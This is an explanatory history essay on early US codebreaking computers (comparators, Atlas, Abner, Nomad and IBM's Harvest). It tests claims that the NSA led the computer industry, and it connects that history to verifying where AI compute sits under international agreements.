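# Cold War codebreaking computers and the prospect of secret government leads in computing power

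## Why did codebreakers need so much computing power?

Governments that agree to limit artificial intelligence (AI) development will need to know where the world's AI computers are. Training a leading model takes a great many specialized chips, which inspectors can count if they know which buildings to visit. An agreement could fail if one state secretly held a large stock of computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the risk of such cheating substantial, because a state may see a strategic benefit in it. The report examines how to locate AI computers, confirm that known computers are not running a large training job, and confirm that the results of model tests are authentic. The second goal depends on the first, since inspectors cannot check how a computer is used until they find it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)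 lists ways to look for hidden sites, including inspections, infrared satellite images and the records of companies that supply data centers.

During the Cold War, the US government was ahead of the computer market. From the late 1940s, its codebreaking agencies bought or built some of the most advanced computers in existence and kept their purpose secret. Much of what outsiders know comes from histories that the codebreakers' organization sponsored and later declassified, and these histories sometimes disagree.

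Two small military offices began the work, the Army's Signal Intelligence Service and the Navy's OP-20-G. Both changed names several times. In 1949 the government merged them into the Armed Forces Security Agency, which the National Security Agency (NSA) replaced in 1952. Snyder (1977), in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry*, uses "NSA" and "Agency" interchangeably for these two bodies, and "the agency" here refers to both. The agency produces signals intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, whether or not anyone breaks a cipher. Cryptanalysis is the part of this work that recovers the content of enciphered messages without the key.

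### Comparing, counting and sorting

A cipher replaces the letters of a message according to a key that sender and receiver share. Cipher machines of the 1930s and 1940s, such as the German Enigma, changed the replacement at every letter by turning a set of wired wheels. Three wheels with 26 positions each give 26 × 26 × 26, or 17,576, combinations before the sequence repeats. The output looks random but contains slight patterns. Codebreakers had to find these patterns, which showed only in large amounts of text.

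Boone and Hearn (2015), in *Cryptology's Role in the Early Development of Computer Capabilities in the United States*, describe analysts who needed to search millions of characters of cipher text for repeats, because a repeat might mean that the enemy had used a stretch of key twice. Ideally, the search would take little longer than the enemy had taken to transmit the messages. Colin Burke, a university historian whom NSA cleared to read its archives, writes in *It Wasn't All Magic* (2002) that the German specialists in charge of Enigma knew about statistical attacks and fast film-reading machines, but calculated that the messages would have no military value by the time any machine had finished the analysis.

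Codebreaking involves very little of the arithmetic used in physics or artillery, such as the long chains of multiplication behind a ballistics table. A codebreaker mostly needs to check whether two letters match, count the matches so far, and find where else the same string appears. When the Army's codebreakers designed their own computer, Abner, they found that ordinary instructions made typical jobs slow and clumsy. They raised the number of instructions from 15 to 31, and Snyder believes the result was the first instruction set to emphasize mainly non-arithmetic operations.

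The Cold War increased the amount of data to process. After the Soviet cipher changes of 1948, the agency relied more heavily on unenciphered text, voice traffic and traffic analysis, none of which required codebreaking. Traffic analysis draws conclusions from call signs, transmitter locations and the flow of messages without reading them. Burke writes that this shift forced the agency to become one of the world's largest data processors.

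More speed does not help with every cipher problem. In *Computers-The Wailing Wall*, an internal NSA article from the years when computers were still new there, Meyer gives the example of a cipher that uses one scrambled alphabet for a whole message. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ such alphabets. A machine that tried ten million a second would need over a trillion years to try them all, and a simple scoring rule would rank many wrong alphabets above the right one. A person with fifty groups of cipher text could solve it quickly. Machines suited tasks that somebody had already reduced to an exact, highly repetitive routine, such as sliding a known key along every new message to see where it fitted.

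### A worked example

When one page of English is laid above another, about 6.69% of the letters match the letters directly below them. NSA's *The Index of Coincidence* (1955), a revision of a pamphlet that the Navy first issued in 1929, gives the calculation. About 130 letters in every 1,000 are E, so the chance of an E above an E is 0.130 × 0.130, or 1.69%. The chance is 0.85% for T and 0.64% for N, and adding the chances for all 26 letters gives the total. In random text, each letter of the alphabet has a 1 in 26 chance of appearing, so the same sum gives 1/26, or about 3.8%.

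This difference remains after encipherment if two messages use the same key in the same places. At any one place, the key turns a given letter into one particular cipher letter, so the two cipher texts agree in exactly the places where the original texts agree. Their rate of agreement is still 6.7%, whereas with different keys it drops to about 3.8%. By counting agreements, an analyst who knows nothing about the key can tell whether two messages used the same one.

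Codebreakers used machines to find depths, which are sets of two or more messages enciphered with the same stretch of key. The shared key makes these messages vulnerable. If the cipher adds key to text, subtracting one enciphered message from another cancels the key and leaves a mixture of the two original texts. Separating them took knowledge of the language and good guesses about context, and Meyer considered an experienced human reader unbeatable at it.

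The pamphlet describes a 1925 exercise in which the U.S. Battle Fleet sent 13 messages in a cipher of its own. Analysts lined up each message with every other. One pair showed 12 matches in 140 places, where chance would give 5.4, and another showed 14 in 220, against 8.5 by chance. Both pairs turned out to share a key. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because two unrelated messages of that length would have at least 14 matches about one time in twenty. Since 13 messages make 78 pairs, a handful of false alarms was likely even in this small exercise.

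Now take 10,000 messages. Correspondents who share one long key may start at different points in it, so an analyst has to slide each message along the other and count again at every offset. With 100 offsets for each pair, the numbers are:

- pairs of messages: 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000
- alignments to test: 49,995,000 × 100 = 4,999,500,000

Each of these five billion alignments requires many letter comparisons. Burke gives 200 letters as a typical message length. If the offsets run about fifty places in either direction, two such messages overlap by about 175 letters on average, and the whole job takes about 875 billion comparisons. At its design goal of 20,000 comparisons a minute, the Comparator, an electronic machine that the Navy commissioned in 1937, would have needed more than 80 years. Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1944, read tape at 5,000 characters a second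 and would have needed five and a half years at one comparison per character. Finishing in a day would take about ten million comparisons a second.

Even then the analyst has only a list of candidates. At an overlap of 175 letters, about one unrelated alignment in 25 will by chance score as well as a typical depth, which produces some 200 million false candidates. The pamphlet warns about these chance high scores and suggests comparing the best score with the second best, because if they are close, both are probably accidental. Longer repeats are better evidence. Two-letter matches are 4.65 times as common in aligned English as in random text, and three-letter matches nearly 28 times as common. In *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions*, a declassified wartime paper whose typeset edition is dated 2015, Turing (2015) asked how to weigh such evidence exactly, which, like every refinement of this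 sort, meant more counting. He asked, for example, how probable it is that an alignment is right if two messages overlap by 105 letters and share one four-letter string, two pairs and fifteen single letters.

Sorting can partly replace the pair-by-pair search. If a clerk punches every short stretch of every message onto a card and puts the cards in alphabetical order, identical stretches end up next to each other and nobody has to compare the rest. But sorting finds only unbroken repeats. The second pair of fleet messages from 1925 had no repeated two-letter or three-letter groups, only single matches scattered through the text, so sorting would have missed the pair.

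### Machines for one job and machines for any job

Through the 1930s and World War II, the codebreakers' standard equipment was punched-card machinery, mostly from IBM. It could sort and count almost anything, but it was slow, and a full coincidence count on a long message could take days. For speed, the Army and Navy turned to special-purpose machines, whose circuits were designed for one task or a narrow family of tasks.

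The Bombe, the best known of the codebreaking machines, was built to attack Enigma. An analyst guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, and the Bombe tested wheel positions to find those that could have turned the guess into the cipher text. National Cash Register designed and built the US Navy's version in Dayton, Ohio. According to Boone and Hearn, the Navy had more than a hundred of them at its codebreaking site in Washington. The machines were useless against ciphers that did not work like Enigma.

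The comparators had wider uses. The first came from Vannevar Bush, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who later ran much of America's wartime science. Two loops of tape, each carrying a message as a pattern of holes, ran together past a light. Where holes lined up, light reached a photocell and an electronic counter added one. After each full circuit, one tape moved forward one letter and the count began again. This is the sliding procedure from the worked example, and it applies to any cipher in which depth might occur. Snyder draws the same distinction among wartime machines generally, between those that suited only one problem and those that performed one function, such as comparing or counting, and could be used on several problems.

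Bush's machine also shows that a specification can overstate what a machine can do. It had to handle data 160 times as fast as a tabulator, the card machine it was meant to beat. It reached Washington in June 1938 and would not start. Its tape punch, which was supposed to be the simple part, never made accurate tapes. Late that year Laurance Safford, the officer in charge of OP-20-G, congratulated Bush on a reliable machine, but in 1940 he admitted that it had never worked. MIT rebuilt it, and according to Burke it helped to break the Japanese naval attachés' cipher machine in 1942.

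People can program a general-purpose computer for any task. Meyer says its value lies in performing simple operations in whatever order somebody specifies. Its main weakness is that somebody has to write those instructions, and a method that an analyst could explain in minutes might need thousands of lines of code and months of a programmer's time. Special-purpose machines were expensive and slow to design, and Snyder notes that in some cases the problem had disappeared by the time the machine was ready. The agency kept building them after the war anyway, alongside its computers, because a circuit that does only one thing can do it very fast.

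Colossus has features of both types. Boone and Hearn call it the world's first large-scale electronic digital computer, and its operators could change its logic with plugs and switches. But its builders made it for one target, the Lorenz machine that enciphered German teleprinter messages, so by the definitions above it is a special-purpose machine.

### Three meanings of "lead"

Claims that the agency was ahead of the computer industry often don't specify what kind of lead it had. An organization can lead in speed on a given task, in having the best single machine, or in the total capacity of all its machines, and it can have one of these leads without the others. During the Second World War, for example, American codebreakers led in speed on their own tasks but had no general-purpose digital computer. Burke writes that they built some of the most sophisticated electronic machines in the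 world, but that the pressure of one crisis after another kept them from creating the general-purpose computer.

The declassified histories mix these meanings, sometimes within one book. The foreword to Burke's history quotes a retired senior NSA officer who says that the early agency and its predecessors "drove the computer industry", a claim about influence and perhaps about the best machines. Burke writes in his introduction that NSA has arguably been the largest single user of advanced computers in the world, which is a claim about total capacity. The figures for Bush's proposals concern speed on codebreaking tasks, and one chapter describes the devices as hundreds of times more powerful than tabulators, while the next describes them as ten to a hundred times faster.

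Snyder and Burke also wrote for different purposes. Snyder, who joined the Army's codebreakers in the 1930s, wrote for the public about what the agency had done for the computer industry, and secrecy rules prevented him from explaining what the machines were for. Burke thought this made the story look too smooth, and preferred to ask what the industry could not or would not do for the agency. His question is more useful for judging a lead, since some of the agency's machines had no commercial rivals simply because no commercial customer wanted one. The lack of a competitor to a coincidence counter, for example, is little evidence that the agency was ahead in computing generally.

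Total computing capacity matters most for an agreement on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses limits on training compute as a proxy for limits on dangerous development. Compute is the processing power available for training or running AI models. Many ordinary machines working together can exceed such a limit even if none is the best in the world.

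## How did the codebreakers come to own some of the first computers?

In early 1946 the Navy's codebreakers had been promised several million dollars for new machines, but they did not plan to buy a computer. Their wish list, Program Monogram, included a faster comparator and perhaps an electronic successor to the Bombe. Burke writes in *An Introduction to a Historic Computer Document* that even this team, which included some of the country's best engineers and mathematicians, did not think a general-purpose computer was realistic for codebreaking. They expected to keep building separate circuits for each method.

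That July and August, the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering gave a lecture course on computers. The school had just finished ENIAC, an electronic calculator for artillery tables. Its operators set it up for each new problem by plugging in cables. The lecturers described a machine that would keep its instructions in the same memory as its data, so operators could change its task by loading a new program. John von Neumann, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, planned to build one there.

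Howard Campaigne, the technical leader of the Navy's codebreakers, sent a young officer named James Pendergrass to listen. Snyder (1964), in *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers*, and Burke both say he came back convinced, though Snyder calls him a mathematician and Burke calls him a physicist.

### One machine for many ciphers

Pendergrass wrote his first report in October 1946 and a second, with Campaigne, in December. He conceded that a computer would do some jobs more slowly than the fast machines his readers already owned. But he claimed that it could do every job that any of their machines did, and many of them faster. To prove this, he wrote programs for a computer that did not yet exist. One counted coincidences, as the comparators did. Others attacked a problem from the four-wheel naval Enigma and imitated the Hagelin, a cipher machine that several countries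 used.

The computer was poor value if used for only one task. Pendergrass estimated that it would solve a regular Enigma problem in seven minutes, while a Bombe took twenty minutes plus the time to set it up. But a Bombe had cost $45,000, and Burke puts the computer's likely cost at ten times as much. The Navy eventually paid about $950,000, the price of 21 Bombes. Leaving out set-up time, 21 Bombes could finish 21 runs in twenty minutes, while a computer running at Pendergrass's estimated speed would finish fewer than three.

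His better argument was that the target of a special-purpose machine could disappear before the machine was ready. Building one could take two years, and most of the Navy's fast wartime machines had come too late. The Navy soon lost another target this way. In March 1948 its contractor formed a team to build Hiawatha, a $1 million electronic Bombe aimed at one Soviet cipher machine. On April 11 the Soviets took that machine off the air, and the Navy cancelled the project. If the Navy had prepared its attack on a programmable computer, it could still have used the computer on other targets.

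Pendergrass did not say how long the programs would take to write. Writing them for the finished computer took far longer than he had imagined, and programmers' time for the Army's first computer cost $130,000 a year. All his examples were attacks on ciphers, and he did not claim the computer would be good at sorting large volumes of intercepted text, which was a growing part of the agency's work after 1948.

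The Bureau of Ships, which supervised the codebreakers' purchases, wondered whether to let von Neumann and others bear the cost of the first, uncertain stages. Joseph Wenger, who ran the Navy's codebreaking organization, wanted a foothold before another branch of the Navy could establish a monopoly. He told the Bureau that he needed a "special analytical machine", which made the computer sound like the equipment he usually bought. He named the computer Atlas.

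Wenger's staff had expected to buy Atlas from a company or from the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. But by April 1947 the radio and electronics company RCA was backing away from making computers, and the Bureau's program was moving very slowly. RCA had also failed to perfect the Selectron, an electrostatic tube intended as the computer's fast memory. Some of the staff wanted to pause the project, but the group voted narrowly to go ahead, using a magnetic drum in place of the Selectron. Drums delivered data at most 1/400 as fast as the delay lines that other designers were using.

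### A supplier with other customers

The Navy gave the job to Engineering Research Associates (ERA), a company in St. Paul, Minnesota. After the war, several firms had refused to build more codebreaking machines because the work required security clearances and guarded premises, and they saw little profit in equipment with so few uses. A group of naval officers who knew the wartime machines therefore founded ERA in 1946. Snyder says a blanket contract from the Bureau of Ships kept the company going. The codebreakers could assign numbered tasks under it at short notice for as long as the money lasted, and Atlas was Task 13.

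ERA received the design contract in August 1947 and delivered Atlas on December 8, 1950. Little of the basic design came from secret work. Its logic followed von Neumann's plans, and ERA borrowed heavily from Whirlwind, a computer MIT was building. Atlas's drum held 16,384 words of 24 bits each, or about 48 kilobytes.

Atlas was slow at first because it had to wait for each word on the drum to come round to the reading head. Snyder gives the average wait as 8,500 microseconds. The codebreakers then renumbered the places on the drum so that the next instruction came round just as the computer finished the previous one. This technique, which they called interlacing, cut the wait to 32 microseconds in the best case. Programmers had to work out the timing by hand on sheets of paper two feet by three.

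ERA was never as captive to the Navy as Wenger had hoped. It started with very little working capital, and its founders feared that the Navy could not provide enough work. By the end of 1947, Navy contracts made up less than half of its business. ERA worked for the atomic energy agencies, agreed to develop a drum computer for IBM and had a division that designed sanitary trucks for airports. It also lost a lot of money trying to revive the Rapid Selector, a document-searching machine Vannevar Bush had devised. John Parker, ERA's president, had to remind his staff sternly that the codebreakers came first. Several founders left, some for companies entering the computer business.

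In August 1950 the columnist Drew Pearson exposed ERA's special relationship with the Navy in his "Washington Merry-Go-Round". The Navy told the codebreakers to go back to ordinary contracting. Its auditors, angry about the open-ended contracts, went through ERA's accounts in such detail that both sides became bitter. The Navy threatened to end much of ERA's secret work just as the new Soviet ciphers were increasing the need for it. Relations were so bad that when Atlas arrived that December, Wenger could not even arrange a letter of thanks to the engineers.

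ERA needed cash and sold itself to Remington Rand, an office-equipment company that had already bought the makers of the UNIVAC business computer. The audits became stricter. In 1954 the Navy's lawyers refused to let the company charge the government for the $3,000 a year it had paid Stanford Hooper, a retired naval officer who had pressed for codebreaking machines since the 1930s.

By then ERA had few defenders inside the agency. After the Army and Navy codebreakers merged, most of the computer staff came from the Army side, which had long used IBM equipment and thought highly of the company. ERA received only one major new computer contract from the agency until later in the decade.

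The Navy had created ERA as a supplier from nothing, but had not guaranteed it enough work to survive without outside customers. The unusual contracts that tied ERA to the codebreakers also attracted attention from the press and auditors.

### The Army builds its own

The Army's codebreakers had no contractor like ERA. They had sent an engineer who knew little mathematics to the Moore School, and he came back unimpressed. They started looking for a computer only after reading Pendergrass's report, and after about two years they still hadn't found anyone who would build one.

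The makers of UNIVAC wanted the work but could not promise a suitable machine within a reasonable time. UNIVAC also stored everything as coded decimal digits and letters, while many cipher jobs required operations on single bits. Raytheon, a defense electronics company, offered a computer in three years for $350,000, then raised the price so far that the Army stopped negotiating. In 1948 Reeves Instrument Corporation offered one within a year for $150,000, but it left the digital computer business just as serious talks began.

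The Bureau of Standards then agreed to supply a design, but fell behind because it was busy with SEAC, a computer for its own use. Its engineers also resisted the special circuits that the Army wanted. In 1949 the Army's engineers decided to build the machine, called Abner, themselves, although they had never designed a computer before.

Because they built Abner themselves, they could put in whatever the codebreakers asked for. Its most unusual instruction, "Swish", carried out the whole sliding procedure of a comparator. It took two streams of text from memory, compared them in groups of up to 63 characters, counted the groups that matched and stored the count. Then it shifted one stream by up to eight characters for the next comparison. According to Snyder, having so many complex instructions made Abner extremely hard to maintain, and its tape drives, card reader and typewriter often broke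 down. Atlas was simpler and usually worked more than 90% of the time.

These were the agency's main early computers. The costs are for the first machine of each type.

| Computer | First in service or delivered | Builder | Cost | Internal memory | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas I | December 1950 | ERA | $950,000 | Drum, 16,384 words of 24 bits | Interlaced drum |
| Abner | April 1952 | Army codebreakers | $600,000 | Mercury delay lines, 1,024 words of 45 bits | Instructions for comparing text; tapes that ran during computation |
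| Atlas II | October 1953 | ERA, under Remington Rand | $1,250,000 | Electrostatic tubes, 1,024 words of 36 bits, plus a 16,384-word drum | Two memory addresses in each instruction |
| Bogart | July 1957 | ERA, under Remington Rand | – | Magnetic cores, 20-microsecond cycle | Logic circuits made from diodes and magnetic cores |
| Solo | March 1958 | Philco | $1,007,700 | Magnetic cores, 4,096 words | Transistors in place of tubes |

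Abner's memory stored data as pulses of sound travelling through tubes of mercury. Magnetic cores, small rings that each hold one bit, replaced this kind of memory during the 1950s.

The Bogart computer took its name from a city editor of the *New York Sun*, because its job was to edit. Intercepted material arrived in many formats and full of errors, and the agency wanted a cheaper computer to clean it up before the large machines used it. Five Bogarts eventually entered service, and they were so reliable that analysts used them for much other work.

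Solo was a desk-sized copy of Atlas II. The agency planned to place forty of them in analysts' offices. But the first needed about a year of repairs after delivery, and the agency never ordered another.

### Testing the "firsts"

Snyder's 1977 article ends with a chronology of "firsts" that he credits to the agency. Several are true only because he worded them narrowly. For example, he calls Atlas I, which was among the first computers in the United States, the country's first parallel electronic computer with drum memory. A parallel computer moves all the bits of a word at once. SEAC was already working in the summer of 1950, but it was serial, moving bits one after another, and had no drum. Abel, a training copy of Atlas that the Navy's codebreakers built in 1949, had a drum but used slow electrical relays.

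Atlas was not clearly the fastest either. In August 1950, before Atlas arrived, the agency estimated that producing one of the matrices needed for new Navy call signs would take five hours by hand, three minutes on Atlas and 20 seconds on SEAC, an unclassified computer in a civilian laboratory. But when the agency rented time on SEAC at $24 an hour, the computer kept making errors. On September 19, about 25 people from the signals intelligence agencies came to watch it, and it produced nothing useful in twelve hours. Atlas's real advantage was probably its reliability, which is not on Snyder's list of firsts.

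Snyder also strengthened some claims over time. In his 1964 history, he wrote only that Abner was among the first computers in the country to run magnetic tapes successfully while computing. In the 1977 chronology, he credited it with the "first use" of computation at the same time as input and output. The earlier wording is safer, since he cites no survey of rival machines in either work.

He claims that the second Atlas II was the first computer with core memory delivered to an American customer. He dates the delivery to November 1954 in the article and to December in the earlier history. MIT had put core memory into Whirlwind in 1953 but kept that computer, so the claim holds only if it is limited to computers delivered to customers.

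Solo has the weakest claim to being first. Snyder calls it the first completely transistorized computer in the United States and "undoubtedly the first in the world", but his 1964 parts list for Solo includes eight vacuum tubes. Britain's atomic research laboratory at Harwell had a transistor computer, CADET, running in 1955, and MIT had its TX-0 in 1956, two years before Philco delivered Solo. In 1964 Snyder had written more cautiously that the January 1955 proposal was for "probably" the country's first large transistorized computer. That description of a plan seems to have become a claim about the finished machine.

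The agency had some of the best individual machines of the early 1950s, but other organizations had comparable ones at about the same time. ERA also sold its designs openly. It offered a near-copy of Atlas I as the ERA 1101, named after Task 13 (1101 is 13 in binary). Snyder reports that ERA built only one, for its own office in Arlington, Virginia, because a more powerful model was already on the way. That model was the 1103, the commercial version of Atlas II, which became part of the UNIVAC line. The agency had paid for the development, and any customer with enough money could then buy almost the same computer.

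### Nomad

In the early 1950s, the agency most needed a machine for handling data. By 1955, more than 2,000 listening positions were sending the agency 37 tons of intercepted material a month. Hundreds of punched-card machines could not keep up, and neither Atlas nor Abner could replace them. The agency wanted one computer, Nomad, to do the work of about 400 tabulators.

ERA had produced the original design but was out of favor by the time the agency asked for bids. IBM apparently did not seriously compete for the contract. Its engineers were busy with other government computers, and its managers worried that federal money would weaken the company's patents. Raytheon, which had let the Army down over Abner, received a letter contract in September 1951 and a full one in May 1952. The agency agreed to pay all of Raytheon's costs plus a fixed fee.

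Raytheon promised a tape system that would hold 180 million characters, as much as 2.3 million punched cards could hold. The tapes were three inches wide and carried 36 channels. They stopped and started a hundred times a second, which according to Snyder made the drive sound like a machine gun, and engineers built a housing to muffle it. Raytheon changed its mind about the type of main memory, and ERA kept revising the underlying design into 1953. One of the leading engineers could not work freely because of a problem with his security clearance, and others resigned. Raytheon ran short of money and asked for payment in advance.

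The agency cancelled the contract in June 1954, after a review concluded that Nomad would probably be out of date by the time it arrived. By then the agency had spent about $3,250,000, more than three times the cost of Atlas I, and had only three test models of the tape drive.

Businesses, like the agency, needed to sort and store large files, so they also had a use for a machine like Nomad. About two months after Nomad was cancelled, Raytheon proposed to sell a computer that differed only slightly from Nomad's basic design. The project led to the Datamatic 1000, Honeywell's first computer. The agency's mistake was to order Nomad before anyone had made large tape systems work. As the only customer, it paid for all the failed experiments. When the agency took delivery of Bogart in 1957, it connected the computer to IBM's Type 727 tape drives, which by then were close to an industry standard.

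But Swish, like the coincidence counters, had no commercial market, so waiting would not have helped. The agency had to design it or pay the full cost of having someone else do so. An organization can save money by waiting a few years if the market will eventually meet its needs; otherwise it has to keep paying for as long as it has them.

### Snyder and Burke on the industry

Snyder's 1977 article traces many commercial products to agency contracts and presents even Nomad mainly as a source of useful techniques. Burke asks what the industry could not or would not do for the agency, and so draws attention to the refusals and withdrawals. Between 1947 and 1954, RCA, Reeves and Raytheon each failed to deliver a computer the codebreakers were counting on, and the codebreakers lost control of ERA.

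Part of this disagreement comes from the audience Snyder was writing for. In his 1964 history, which the Defense Department marked for official use only, his view of Nomad was close to Burke's. He called it an "expensive failure" and placed some of the blame on the agency, which had signed the contract before settling the design, had not looked closely enough at what the bidders could do, and had too few technical staff to supervise the work. In his public article, he attributed the end of the project to Raytheon's loss of staff, delays and cost overruns.

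They still differ on how the agency and the industry affected each other. Snyder mostly traces ideas that moved from the agency to industry, and the 1103 is good evidence that some did. But the agency took the basic plans for Atlas and Abner from university projects that anyone in the field could study. The parts of its work that spread most easily were those other customers could use, such as drum memories and circuits. When its needs were specific to codebreaking, as with Swish, it had to rely on its own engineers or the few firms willing to take secret work.

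Burke does credit the Navy with a good long-term bet. More than a decade passed before general-purpose computers, even with special attachments, could match dedicated machines at cryptanalysis. IBM's attitude changed sooner. In May 1955, less than a year after Nomad ended, the company itself proposed a very fast computer to the agency, and the negotiations that followed led to Harvest.

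## What was Harvest, and how far ahead of commercial machines was it?

Harvest was NSA's most ambitious computer of its time. It was a version of Stretch, IBM's new supercomputer, with an extra unit for comparing and counting streams of text. *HARVEST*, an online collection at fpgacpu.ca that includes papers NSA declassified in 2010, lists the machine as the IBM 7950 and describes it as one of a kind.

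The agency's engineers had first wanted a different machine. In April 1954 Ray Bowman, who had worked on Abner's special instructions, proposed Farmer, a system with any number of special-purpose machines connected to a central general-purpose computer. The computer would handle their storage, input and output, so a new attack on a cipher would need only one new unit. Farmer was an attempt to keep the speed of special-purpose machines without the long wait for each one to be built.

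Bowman expected five years of design work inside the agency, with construction perhaps starting in 1961, when faster components would be available. Then the agency cancelled Nomad. According to Burke, the group studying Farmer added Nomad's data-processing work to the plan, and by 1955 it was under pressure to build something immediately. The group had too few people even to continue the design, and its members seriously considered leaving to start a company.

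### IBM's offer

IBM was also in a hurry to find a customer. In May 1955 it lost the competition for LARC, a supercomputer for the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratory at Livermore, California, to Remington Rand. IBM's engineers already had a research program, Stretch, whose goal was a computer 100 to 200 times as powerful as the best in existence. But the company's managers did not want to pay for a machine that would only demonstrate the research. Within weeks of losing the LARC competition, an IBM representative approached the National Security Agency.

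Burke describes two versions of IBM's offer. The agency could buy circuits two and a half times as fast as the current standard for $2.5 million, or circuits running at ten million pulses a second, ten times the speed of the best components of 1955, for $3.5 million. In either version, the memory would deliver a word in half a microsecond. IBM promised the computer by early 1959.

IBM knew what NSA wanted. IBM's Stephen Dunwell, who had once run the Army codebreakers' machine room, had spent two years in Washington asking federal agencies about their future computer needs, and he visited NSA often. His colleague John McPherson chaired a panel of NSA's Scientific Advisory Board that studied what an ideal codebreaking computer would look like. In early 1955 the panel recommended a design much like Farmer but urged NSA to start building, and McPherson offered IBM's help.

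The agency turned the offer down, and historians give different reasons. In his 1964 history, Snyder wrote that the engineers did not think the fast memory was ready and wanted a design closer to the agency's needs. Burke, who draws on Snyder's diaries, writes that the engineers were eager to accept. They visited IBM's plant in July and had a letter contract drawn up within days. But the agency had just brought in Alva Clark, a former Bell Laboratories vice president, to run research, and his office refused. It objected to paying for development inside a company, particularly of transistors that IBM could then use in its other products.

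Burke's explanation is more convincing because it rests on records from 1955 and because Snyder himself wrote that the technical staff considered the price a great bargain. The doubts about the memory were still reasonable, since IBM did not get the original design to work in time.

After more lobbying, the agency agreed to pay for research but not yet for a computer. One 18-month contract, Silo, supported IBM's work on fast memory. Another, Plantation, paid IBM to design a computer for the agency. IBM kept the patent rights to much of what it developed.

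### From codebreaking computer to attachment

For Plantation, IBM set up a secure area inside its Mohansic laboratory. The agency arranged high-level clearances for the staff, and Snyder asked one codebreaking group after another for written descriptions of their secret methods. The descriptions filled a library at the laboratory. Burke calls the arrangement a new version of ERA, the Navy's captive contractor, inside IBM.

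Los Alamos, the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratory, soon accepted substantially the same offer from IBM that NSA had refused, and the commission signed a contract for a Stretch computer in 1956. The laboratory's physicists needed to multiply very quickly and work with extremely large numbers, while NSA needed to process huge volumes of input and perform logical operations on two streams of data at once. IBM's managers also wanted a design they could sell to businesses, which cared more about cost and reliability.

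IBM had too few qualified designers for three separate projects, so it formed a "3-in-1" committee, which proposed a shared central computer with an arithmetic unit for the physicists and a streaming unit for the codebreakers. To save money, the designers later made both units share some circuits with the central computer. The agency therefore had to buy the expensive arithmetic unit too, although its work needed little such arithmetic.

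IBM delivered the design in May 1957. Farmer would have used a central computer to direct traffic among many codebreaking machines. In IBM's design, the codebreaking part was a single attachment to Stretch. This attachment, which Burke also calls the "bump", was a much more elaborate version of Abner's Swish instruction, which slid two texts past each other and counted matches. IBM left room to connect other special-purpose units later, but the agency could not detach the bump itself. Snyder admitted in 1964 that this violated Farmer's basic principle.

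The agency had lost control of the design because Los Alamos had ordered first and IBM could spread the cost of Stretch over several customers. A computer built entirely around codebreaking would have had only one buyer, so IBM decided it would cost too much. The agency had no other supplier ready to build one.

### The price

By late 1957, IBM's proposal for the complete system had risen to more than $10 million. Howard Engstrom, a founder of ERA who was now a senior official at NSA, wanted better terms or an end to the project. He thought that IBM was not far ahead of other suppliers and that Harvest would take money from his own plans. These included Project Lightning, a separate search for faster circuits that some popular accounts confuse with Harvest. He walked out of one meeting when IBM's representative said that the company would reveal only "company confidential" information. Engstrom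 had come to NSA from Remington Rand, IBM's main rival, so he, like McPherson, was not a disinterested adviser.

The director, John Samford, overruled Engstrom because the agency had already invested so much. The main costs, from Burke's account, were:

| Stage | What the agency paid for or was asked to pay for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | IBM's offer of a first Stretch computer, refused | $3,500,000 |
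| From 1955 | Research on memory, design and tapes | $1,987,000 |
| June 1959 | Stretch, the streaming unit and the Tractor tape system | $11,400,000 |
| Soon afterwards | More high-speed memory | $3,000,000 |
| Within six months | Increase in IBM's estimate for the streaming unit and tapes | $5,500,000 |
| Before and after delivery | First software | More than $4,000,000 |

If the agency paid the whole increase, Harvest cost about $22 million before software and $26 million with it. The original $3.5 million would have bought a much smaller system, so only part of the difference is an overrun. Burke writes that IBM underestimated the cost of its special components by about 100%, while Snyder puts the overrun for the whole system at about 32%. These figures are probably compatible, because an extra $5.5 million would double the price of the special components but add only about a third to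 the $16.4 million already committed.

The agency had little influence over the work. In March 1959 a young engineer it had sent to monitor the project wrote that the agency had "a firm hold on the IBM leash" and was "being dragged down the street". He complained that IBM was designing the machine while building it, so nobody could check the design in advance without causing an expensive delay.

### How the machine worked

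An ordinary computer of the period fetched an instruction, carried it out on one or two pieces of data and then fetched the next. To compare two long texts, it had to repeat a short loop of instructions for every pair of letters. Harvest could also work this way, using its Stretch part. But in its streaming mode, the programmer described the whole operation in advance, and the circuits applied it to one character after another.

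1. **Setup.** The programmer filled in 20 setup words. These specified how many bits made up a character, where each stream began, and how the machine should step through it.
2. **Reading.** Two units, called P and Q, each fetched 64-bit words from memory and cut them into characters of up to eight bits. By starting Q one place later on each pass, the programmer could slide one message along another.
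3. **Combining.** A logic unit took one character from each stream and combined them in any of 32 ways. It could test whether they matched, for example, or subtract one from the other to remove a key.
4. **Looking up.** Another unit could turn the characters into a memory address and read whatever was stored there, such as a score for how common a pair of letters is in a language.
5. **Counting.** One counter kept track of events such as matches, and another unit added up scores. The programmer could set a threshold for either. When the total reached it, the machine produced a signal that could change what happened next, for example by interrupting the run.
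6. **Writing.** A third unit, R, sent the results back to memory as a new stream.

The machine could also follow a "triangular" pattern, in which each round had one step fewer than the last. This suits a search for depths, in which each message is compared only with those after it, so the number of comparisons falls by one each time.

The streaming unit, whose circuits were designed for sliding and matching, handled one character every 0.3 microseconds, or about 3.3 million a second. At that speed, Harvest would have made the 875 billion comparisons in the earlier example of 10,000 messages in about three days, compared with five and a half years for Colossus. At the 0.2 microseconds IBM had originally planned, the comparisons would have taken two days. Restarting the streams for each of the five billion alignments would have taken additional time.

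Harvest had two kinds of magnetic-core memory. The main memory held 98,304 words, or about 786,000 eight-bit characters, and delivered a word in 2.18 microseconds. The fast memory held 2,048 words and took 0.9 microseconds. IBM had planned to use a new kind of core with several holes for the fast memory, but dropped the plan in May 1960 because it could not finish the work in time. The replacement used two ordinary ring-shaped cores for each bit. The fast memory was split into two banks, and the machine could start on one before the other had finished, which sometimes brought it close to the goal of half a microsecond.

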